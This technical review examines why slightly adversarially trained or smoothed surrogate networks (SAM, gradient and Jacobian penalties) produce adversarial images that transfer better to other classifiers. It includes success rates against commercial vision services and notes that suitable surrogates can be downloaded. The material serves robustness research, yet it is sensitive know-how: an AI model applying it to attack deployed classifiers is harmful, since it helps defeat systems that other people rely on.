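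A large pattern has many small parts, and several may predict the label about equally well. Two ordinary networks can therefore rely on different parts, and a perturbation that alters the parts used by one may not affect the other. Mild adversarial training discourages reliance on the most fragile parts. According to the team, the remaining features overlap with those of every ordinary network, even though the features of ordinary networks need not overlap much with one another. Training at a large budget also removes features that the target models still depend on, so an attack on such a surrogate no longer changes those features.

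### Evidence for entanglement

To test whether entangled features exist, the team trained a classifier that could use only non-robust features and tested it on images in which only robust features were informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier would do no better than chance.

To build the training set, the researchers made ten adversarial examples from each CIFAR-10 image, one targeting each class, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. They labelled each example with its target class. The visible content of the images was unrelated to these labels, so the classifier had to learn from the perturbations.

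They built the test set using an adversarially trained network. They took a randomly chosen image and altered it, with no limit on the total change, until its penultimate-layer activations in that network resembled those of a second image. They then gave the altered image the second image's label. Because the starting image was random, only the adversarially trained network's features gave information about that label.

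As *Robust Feature Leakage* describes, a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature, so the first classifier might have learned some robust features. As a control, the team trained another classifier on perturbations that always aimed at the next class in the list. The robust features of each training image then indicated its original class, which was always the wrong answer, so relying on them at all should push accuracy below the chance level of 10%. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers, in per cent, for test images made with networks of four training budgets.

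| Classifier's training labels | Budget 1/16 | Budget 1/4 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class for each image | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Next class in the list | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The control classifier's accuracy stayed above chance throughout. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so even 11.1% is unlikely to be luck. These figures are lower bounds, because the robust features reduced the classifier's accuracy.

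The columns for the networks trained at 1/2 and 1 are more informative than those for 1/16 and 1/4. The training perturbations had a limit of 0.5, which is large enough to reverse many features of a network trained at 1/16 or 1/4. Those features are non-robust by the standard used to build the training set, so some overlap would be unsurprising. For the networks trained at 1/2 and 1, the control reached 14.3% and 13.2%. Entangled features therefore seem to exist on CIFAR-10, but the experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's behaviour they account for.

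The corresponding figures on ImageNet-9 look stronger, at 22% to 24% against a stated chance level of 11.1%, but accuracy above that level is weak evidence of any kind of feature. Of the 203 ImageNet categories in the dataset, 118 are dogs and only three are frogs. A balanced set could contain at most about 35,000 photographs, and the team trained on 200,000, so the training set was not balanced. If the test set had the same proportions, a classifier could score 58% by answering "dog" every time.

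### What an ordinary network recognises

To compare features between networks, the team gave the same altered images to a separately trained ordinary network. They reasoned that high accuracy would mean this network used the same features as the one the images came from. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training budget of the network used to make the images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
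| 0 | 58.3 | 51.9 |
| 1/256 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| 1/64 | 82.2 | 75.5 |
| 1/32 | 83.7 | 76.7 |
| 1/16 | 79.9 | 76.3 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 | 63.4 |
| 1/2 | 69.2 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 47.2 |

Accuracy peaked at a budget of 1/32 on both datasets, close to the budget of about 1/16 that gave the best transfer in the same study. The smallest budget, 1/256, raised accuracy by 19 points on CIFAR-10, although it changes each pixel value by less than a fiftieth of a grey level when spread evenly over the image. Springer and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different starting weights for the ordinary network and saw the same behaviour.

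The overlap was one-sided. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network correctly classified 69.2% of the images made with a network trained at 1/2, but a network trained at 1/2 correctly classified only 9.9% of the images made with an ordinary network, which is no better than chance. Part of this asymmetry comes from how the images are made. Small changes are enough to alter an ordinary network's activations, so the images made with it look almost the same as the random images they started from, and a robust network presumably continues to respond to the original content.

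In these tests, as in a transfer attack, the researcher uses one network's gradients to alter an image and then gives the image to another network. A smoother network could produce images that work on more networks even if it used the same features as a rougher one. The rise from budget 0 to 1/32 is therefore consistent with shared features, but smoothness could also explain it.

Discarded features may explain the fall at larger budgets, but so may the lower accuracy of strongly robust networks on clean images. The network trained at a budget of 1/2 classified 86.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary network. Its features contain less information about the classes, which would limit how well any other network could classify images built from them.

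### Copying another image's activations

A targeted attack might succeed by changing a few especially vulnerable features that both networks happen to share. To find out whether larger numbers of features transfer, Springer and colleagues ran an attack in the NeurIPS study that aimed at a full set of activations instead of a class. Let $h_F(x)$ be the penultimate activations of the surrogate for an image $x$. Starting from a different image $x_0$, they looked for

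$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\big\|h_F(x)-h_F(x_0+\delta)\big\|_2.$$

They chose 10 ImageNet photographs to copy and 990 to start from, all of different classes, which gave 9,900 pairs for each surrogate. They used the same attack as for class targets but left out the blurring, because blurring made these examples transfer less well. They measured representation transfer as the average cosine similarity between $h_G(x)$ and $h_G(x_0+\delta)$, the target model's activations for the copied image and the perturbed one. The table gives the results at six of the ten training budgets.

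| Target model | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.505 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.348 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.577 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.431 | 0.459 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
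| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.422 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

A training budget of just 0.01 raised the cosine on all twelve target models. For seven of the eight convolutional networks, the cosine peaked at 0.1, the best budget for targeted attacks on them, while for the transformers it peaked at larger budgets. At a budget of 5, the cosine was close to or below the ordinary surrogate's level on most convolutional networks, but still above it on ResNet50V2 and all four transformers.

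Target models with larger gains in cosine similarity also tended to have larger gains in class attacks. Across the ten target models for which Springer and colleagues list both results, the improvement in cosine similarity from budget 0 to 0.1 correlates at about 0.77 with the improvement in targeted success under the logit loss. ResNet50V2 gained the most on both measures, and DenseNet121 gained the least.

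On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity peaked at training budgets of 0.03 to 0.05 for nearly every target model, and the gains were smaller. VGG16 rose from 0.736 to 0.749, Xception from 0.609 to 0.667 and ViT from 0.269 to 0.375. A budget of 1 lowered the similarity below its starting level for all ten target models, with ViT falling to 0.134. The same budget improved representation transfer on ImageNet, where it is a milder form of training.

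### What the cosines can show

Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary surrogates have poor representation transfer and that the features of ordinary networks may overlap little. The cosines alone can't establish this, because the paper gives no cosine for the unperturbed pairs. Two unrelated photographs can have a fairly high one. In networks whose last hidden layer uses ReLU units, for instance, the activations are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ and are otherwise unrelated, the expected cosine is roughly

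$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2},$$

which is 0.5 when the two quantities are equal.

The missing baseline affects how large the differences between surrogates on the same target model seem, but not the differences themselves. If the unperturbed pairs had an average cosine of 0.30 in VGG16, the ordinary surrogate would have added 0.033 and the slightly robust one 0.228, about seven times as much. With a baseline of 0.10, they would have added 0.233 and 0.428, a ratio of less than two.

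Cosine levels are also of little use for comparing target models. The ordinary surrogate produced a cosine of 0.529 on CLIP and 0.066 on ViT, yet its class attacks succeeded less often on CLIP than on ViT. CLIP probably assigns fairly similar activations to most photographs, which would raise its cosines.

The team made plots with t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and generally places similar lists close together. With slightly robust surrogates, the perturbed images formed ten clusters, one around each copied photograph. With the ordinary surrogate, they clustered this way only for DenseNet121, and only to some degree. This supports the claim that slightly robust surrogates transfer many more activations, though distances in such plots are hard to interpret precisely.

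The rise and fall could have other explanations. A strongly robust surrogate resists perturbation, so an attack limited to 16/255 may not get as close to the copied activations, even in the surrogate itself. The cosine in the target model could then fall at large training budgets without any loss of shared features. An ordinary surrogate's activations are easy to change, so the attack may match the copied activations through adjustments that have no effect in other models.

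Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but did not transfer, and contained no features that another classifier could learn from. He called them "bugs". An ordinary surrogate may have many more bugs than a slightly robust one. Mild adversarial training could then improve representation transfer by removing bugs without changing the useful features.

The gradient measurements are harder to reconcile with the shared-feature account. Zhang and colleagues found that slight adversarial training made a surrogate's loss gradients less similar to those of an ordinary target, even at the smallest perturbation budget. If the training had given the two models more features in common, one would expect their gradients to become more similar.

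One could defend the shared-feature account by arguing that the gradient at a clean image gives the most weight to whatever changes fastest. Fragile features may therefore dominate the target's gradient there, while a full-sized attack works mainly through slower-changing features that the models share. But this defense makes the account difficult to distinguish from the smoothness explanation, which also concerns what happens over the length of an attack.

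### Gradients that follow the structure of images

The gradients of robust networks also provide evidence about what those networks respond to, without involving a target model. An ordinary classifier's gradient usually looks like noise when plotted as an image, while a robust classifier's often shows recognisable parts of the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offered an explanation based on the manifold of realistic images in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

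At each image, they split the gradient $g$ of a class output into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Small random noise with variance $s^2$ per value changes the output by an average squared amount of $s^2\|g\|^2$, of which $s^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$ comes from noise that leaves the manifold. The share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the manifold is therefore

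$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

This ratio also measures how far the gradient points away from realistic changes to the image. If a network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold.

Robust training might produce such networks even though it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction. A penalty on the squared gradient length splits into two parts:

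$$\lambda\|g\|^2=\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2+\lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

Reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ raises the classification loss because it makes real images harder to tell apart, but reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ does not. A weak penalty should therefore remove mainly off-manifold sensitivity.

This suggests why mild adversarial training could remove what is specific to one network. In a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, every weight update is a combination of training images, so any component of the weights orthogonal to all the images keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Two such classifiers can therefore agree on every real image but differ at random in their response to off-manifold changes. Deep networks are more complicated, but the data presumably leave much of their off-manifold behaviour undetermined too.

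Srinivas and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing (which adds random noise) or adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then measured how much noise in each direction changed the ResNets' output.

Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

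The team also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients show how to make an image more realistic. By a standard measure of how similar two pictures look to people, the resemblance peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. This held across the different training methods and ten random starts.

This rise and fall resembles the curve for transfer, but the two seem to peak at different levels of robustness. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, Srinivas and colleagues used networks from the series that supplied Springer's surrogates and found that gradients gradually looked more like real objects as robustness increased. They found a decline only on 64-by-64 images, after training excessively robust networks themselves. Transfer to ordinary convolutional networks starts to decline above a budget of about 0.1. The networks whose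 gradients look most like real objects are therefore not the best surrogates against ordinary targets.

A likely reason is that the target models are not ideal classifiers. Ordinary targets are quite sensitive to off-manifold perturbations, and an attacker can exploit any of this sensitivity that the surrogate shares. If the sensitivity were entirely random, removing it from the surrogate would not reduce gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues measured a slight reduction, which suggests that ordinary networks share at least some of it. Strong robust training may remove this shared part too.

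### Similarity between networks of different design

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) directly compared the internal activations of different architectures in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They argued that the usual comparisons overestimate similarity because features occur together in natural images. For example, one network may respond to a dog's ears and another to its fur, yet both will respond to the same photographs. Two of the researchers, Springer and Kenyon, had also worked on the transfer studies.

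To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used images built to match one network's activations, much like the altered test images described above. If another network relies on different features, these images will lack them, and its activations will differ. By this measure, ordinary networks of different designs were much less similar than researchers had thought, and adversarial training made networks more similar. The team also found a one-sided overlap between robust networks and ordinary networks of many designs, which they took as further evidence of entanglement.

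An online summary of the work, *a better index of similarity*, adds that as an architecture became more robust, it became more similar to every other architecture, however robust the other was. This differs from the transfer results, where strongly robust surrogates did worse against ordinary targets. The limit on perturbation size may explain the difference. Without a limit, a strongly robust network can produce large, visible patterns that an ordinary network also responds to, but within 16/255 it may not be able to produce enough of them. In that case, strongly robust surrogates would fail because the limit is too small for their features, and not only because they lack features the target uses.

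Images built from a network's gradients still leave smoothness as a possible influence, so comparisons on unaltered photographs are especially useful. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, made both kinds of comparison on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it and CIFAR-10. One of their four measures was linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If $R$ and $R'$ are tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each image and each column adjusted to average zero, then

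$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the two networks treat the same photographs as similar or different. Another measure compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the two networks.

On the full ImageNet, similarity between networks on unaltered photographs rose with robustness by all four measures. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness. With images built from one network's activations, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Part of the earlier finding therefore depends on the dataset, and the rise is most consistent with the constructed images, the test that resembles a transfer attack.

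Pairs of networks also agreed less often on the class of unaltered photographs as their robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the last layer. When they replaced that layer in the ImageNet networks trained at a budget of 3 and trained only the new one, most pairs agreed more often than ordinary networks did. Robust networks can evidently have similar features but use them differently. This matters for targeted attacks, which have to make a network predict a particular class.

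These comparisons are only indirect evidence about slightly robust surrogates. Klabunde and colleagues always compared two networks with the same training budget, whereas the claim about transfer concerns a slightly robust surrogate and an ordinary target. They also tested no budget between 0 and 0.25, the range that contains the best budgets for representation transfer on CIFAR-10 and, for most convolutional networks, on ImageNet.

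*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared networks across training types by testing whether image changes that leave one network's activations the same also leave another's the same. It used two ResNets and two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, each from two random initializations. Adversarially trained networks shared many of these invariances even when their architectures differed. But ResNets that shared many when trained the same way shared fewer when one had ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

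That result fits the finding that attackers do best when the surrogate's training matches the target's. It fits less well with the idea that adversarial training brings a network closer to ordinary ones, although a very small budget might behave differently. The published ImageNet series includes several networks trained at such budgets. Comparing each of them with ordinary networks on unaltered photographs would test the shared-feature claim without an attack, so the smoother network would have no advantage.

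## Surrogates made smooth without adversarial training

Adversarial training smooths a surrogate's loss, but it also exposes the network to perturbed images and may change which image patterns it uses. Other methods smooth the loss while training only on clean images. If they improve transfer as much, the perturbed images are not needed for the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) made a similar comparison that included the full ImageNet.

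### Penalties on sensitivity to the image

Input-gradient regularisation adds the length of the loss gradient to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_2\big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At very small budgets, adversarial training amounts to nearly the same penalty, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\lambda$. Here, however, training uses the gradient at the clean image and never gives the network a perturbed one.

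Input-Jacobian regularisation penalises the sensitivity of all the class scores instead of the loss. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F\big],$$

where $\|J\|_F$ measures the overall size of the matrix. For cross-entropy, the two penalties are related by

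$$\nabla_x\ell=J^{\top}(p-e_y).$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Since $p-e_y$ has length at most $\sqrt2$, a small Jacobian guarantees a small gradient. But a network can also have a small gradient with a large Jacobian if it is confident in the correct class, which brings $p-e_y$ close to zero. The gradient penalty therefore fades on images that the network classifies correctly with near-certainty, while the Jacobian penalty keeps acting on them. This may matter in practice, since the CIFAR-10 surrogates classified all their training images correctly.

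### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has the same nested form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\nu).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights $\theta$ barely affect $L$, the average loss over a batch of training images. Each update computes the gradient at a distance $\rho$ from the current weights, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. To first order, the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the original weights is $L+\rho\|\nabla_\theta L\|$, so SAM penalises the length of the gradient with respect to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested a direct penalty on the square of that length, called explicit gradient regularisation.

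It is not obvious why flatness in the weights should help an attack on images, but the first layer of a network suggests a connection. If the layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, changing the image by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

A network that tolerates this weight change also tolerates the image change. The connection is loose, though, because the equivalent weight change differs for each image, while SAM applies one change to a whole batch. Zhang and colleagues found that both weight-based methods smoothed the loss with respect to the image, but much less than the input penalties did, especially on CIFAR-10.

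### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of surrogate at five strengths, all mild enough to keep accuracy above 90%, with three networks per setting. The table shows transfer success rates (%) at one strength per method. The target model is a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNetV2 for ImageNette.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, untargeted, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, targeted, 8/255 | ImageNette, targeted, 8/255 | ImageNette, targeted, 16/255 |
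|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 39.4 | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 88.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 96.0 | 70.8 | 34.1 | 86.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 94.1 | 75.2 | 36.5 | 79.5 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 94.2 | 54.6 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| SAM | 97.5 | 74.7 | 12.6 | 52.4 |
| SAM and gradient penalty | 97.6 | 81.8 | 46.5 | 93.5 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 98.6 | 85.5 | 41.4 | 83.1 |

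On CIFAR-10, every alternative beat adversarial training in the untargeted attack, and all but explicit gradient regularisation beat it in the targeted attack. Surrogates trained with both SAM and the Jacobian penalty had a targeted success rate almost 25 percentage points higher than adversarially trained ones. This gap is far larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 7 points either way for the adversarially trained surrogates.

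The Jacobian penalty's advantage over adversarial training was less certain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the untargeted test with AutoAttack, the penalty reached 78.9% and adversarial training 80.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. SAM still led with 88.4%.

In targeted attacks on four models at three attack budgets, SAM beat the gradient penalty in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost 10 of the 12 on ImageNette. On ImageNette, it also lost to the Jacobian penalty in all 12.

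The larger images may explain part of this reversal. At the same attack budget, a perturbation's L2 norm can be seven times as large on an ImageNette image as on a CIFAR-10 image, so smoothness should matter more, and SAM provides less of it than the input penalties do. The ImageNette surrogates also started from networks already trained in the ordinary way, which may have left SAM less opportunity to find a different solution.

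Slight adversarial training was most competitive on ImageNette at the largest attack budget, 16/255. There it beat SAM on all four target models and the Jacobian penalty on three of them, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. It also beat the combination of SAM and the Jacobian penalty on MobileNetV2 and Xception. SAM with the gradient penalty beat adversarial training on all four targets in the untargeted attack, but by at most two points, because both methods succeeded more than 95% of the time.

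The commercial services gave similar results. In untargeted attacks at 16/255 on Alibaba's service, attacks from the surrogate adversarially trained at a budget of 1 succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the Jacobian penalty and 86.0% for the gradient penalty. SAM reached 68.2% alone and 93.4% when combined with the gradient penalty.

SAM may also improve surrogates that are not convolutional. Zhang and colleagues compared two published versions of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. At 16/255, adversarial examples made with the ordinary version fooled a DenseNet121 37.6% of the time, and those made with the SAM version fooled it 69.9% of the time. SAM was not the only difference, since the ordinary version had been pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained with strong data augmentation, including mixup, which reduced transfer in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

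### The comparison on the full ImageNet

Gubri and colleagues used Springer and colleagues' ImageNet surrogate, which had a training budget of 0.1, and trained a CIFAR-10 surrogate at a budget of 0.025. They compared these with ordinary networks, networks from earlier in training, and networks trained with SAM. All the surrogates were ResNet-50s. For SAM they chose a $\rho$ several times the standard 0.05 because the resulting adversarial examples transferred better to a separate set of validation models.

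The attack was plain, untargeted I-FGSM with 50 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged for this report from the reported rates for nine target models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack budget | Ordinary | Stopped early | Slightly adversarial | SAM, large $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 63.7 | 86.3 |
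| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.4 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 49.9 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 76.6 | 69.0 |

On CIFAR-10, slight adversarial training did worse than stopping ordinary training early, and at the smallest attack budget it did worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet, early stopping barely helped, while adversarial training more than doubled the success rate at every attack budget.

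Whether SAM or adversarial training does better on ImageNet depends on the size of the attack. SAM led by 7 points at 2/255, the two were about equal at 4/255, and adversarial training led by nearly 8 points at 8/255. This pattern agrees with the ImageNette results and with the view that smoothness matters more in larger attacks. It also suggests that slight adversarial training would do well at 16/255, the main attack budget in the original study, although Gubri and colleagues did not test a budget that large.

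The results differed widely between target models, which the averages do not show. At 4/255, SAM did better on VGG19 and the four residual networks, which resemble the surrogate, while adversarial training did better on DenseNet-201, two Inception networks and two transformers. On ViT-B, one of the transformers, the success rates were 1.8% with the ordinary surrogate, 4.0% with SAM and 17.4% with adversarial training. At 8/255, the SAM surrogate succeeded on ViT-B 9.1% of the time, or 34.7% when the attack also resized the images randomly. The adversarially trained surrogate reached 38.5% without random resizing.

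A variant called AGSAM, which rescales the weight perturbation and modifies the update, had the best average on ImageNet at 4/255, 53.1%. Its lead over adversarial training is small, and the tuning may have favoured SAM and its variants, because Gubri and colleagues tuned $\rho$ for transfer but took the budgets for adversarial training from Springer and colleagues, who had chosen them for different attacks. The training runs were also not repeated for ImageNet, as they were for CIFAR-10.

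### Implications for the two explanations

SAM and penalties on clean images both improve transfer, so a surrogate can transfer better without training on adversarial examples. This fits the smoothness explanation but does not rule out shared features. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had shown that training with a gradient penalty also makes networks somewhat robust, so these networks may learn to avoid the same fragile patterns as adversarially trained ones.

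Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained adversarially, with a gradient penalty, or with a Jacobian penalty had gradients that aligned especially well with one another. The gradient penalty resembles adversarial training most closely. On CIFAR-10, both lowered a ResNet18 surrogate's gradient similarity to an ordinary VGG16 by 0.002. When the target VGG16 was adversarially trained, the gradient penalty raised similarity to 0.174, almost as much as adversarial training did.

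This result weakens the idea that off-manifold training images cause the loss of similarity to ordinary models, because the gradient penalty uses no such images. But the loss here was tiny, so the comparison is weak evidence about the larger losses at high training budgets.

By contrast, the Jacobian penalty raised similarity to the ordinary VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.185, SAM raised it to 0.196, and the two together raised it to 0.219. A surrogate can therefore be smoother than an ordinary one and also better aligned with ordinary targets. Only adversarial training and a few other methods reduce similarity as they smooth the loss.

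Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM raises similarity because a network in a flat region behaves like an average of many networks, so attacking it resembles attacking a group of surrogates. They call this explanation speculative. It is compatible with shared features, because such an average would presumably preserve what different networks have in common. But SAM's weak transfer to ViT-B on ImageNet limits the shared-features idea, since features common to most networks should have helped there too.

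Gubri and colleagues tested a feature-based explanation for the benefit of early stopping, though not of adversarial training. Some researchers had proposed that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so stopping early keeps the features that transfer best. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust features. Transfer from both surrogates peaked partway through training and then fell, whereas the proposal predicted that transfer from the second would keep rising as it learned its features more fully. An ordinary surrogate stopped early was also best against target models trained on either kind of feature.

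They attribute the benefit to flatness instead. On CIFAR-10, transfer peaked just after the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), when the curvature with respect to the weights also dropped. Flatness in the weights can evidently improve transfer without favouring robust features, but adversarial training must do something more, because it gives much better results on transformers.

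### Training cost

Most of the computation in training a network goes into forward and backward passes, which compute the loss and its gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per update, SAM needs two, and adversarial training with $k$ attack steps needs $k+1$. Gubri and colleagues therefore put the computation for adversarial training at 4 times that of ordinary training on ImageNet, with three attack steps, and 8 times on CIFAR-10, with seven. By the same count, the adversarial training in Zhang's study took 11 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and 6 times as much on ImageNette.

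SAM thus requires half as much computation as the adversarial training on ImageNet and a quarter as much on CIFAR-10. A variant, LookSAM, computes the extra gradient only every fifth update after a short initial phase. This reduces the computation to about 1.2 times that of ordinary training, but the success rate on ImageNet at 4/255 was only 34.9%, well below that of full SAM.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how much computation training with the input penalties took. The gradient penalty requires the training program to differentiate a gradient, which takes more computation and memory than an ordinary backward pass. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class. This is manageable for ten classes but not for 1,000, which would require an estimate from a few random combinations of the class scores. Combining either penalty with SAM roughly doubles the computation, since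 each update then computes the penalised loss twice.

These differences matter less to an attacker than they might seem, because one surrogate can produce any number of adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the attacker may not need to train anything, because slightly robust networks are available to download, and Zhang's and Gubri's teams have published their models.

### Use with newer methods

Better surrogates can be combined with techniques that improve the attack. Gubri and colleagues added nine existing techniques to the attack on ImageNet, and all nine had higher average success with the SAM surrogate than with the ordinary one, by 0.4 to 35.5 points.

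Slightly robust surrogates remain useful with a more recent attack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) introduced a method that applies the targeted attack to parts of an image as well as to the whole. It tested the method on a slightly robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each with a training budget of 0.01, and both gave considerably better targeted transfer than ordinary surrogates. With the logit loss, the method raised targeted success on Swin, a vision transformer, from 23.2% to 41.6% using the ResNet-50 and from 13.1% to 25.7% using the ResNet-18.

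This test compared attacks, not ways of training a surrogate. Wang and colleagues also recommend better surrogate training, which they say reduces overfitting to one architecture, but their recommendation is general and includes no ranking of methods. It is therefore unclear how slight adversarial training compares with surrogate-training methods from 2025 and 2026.
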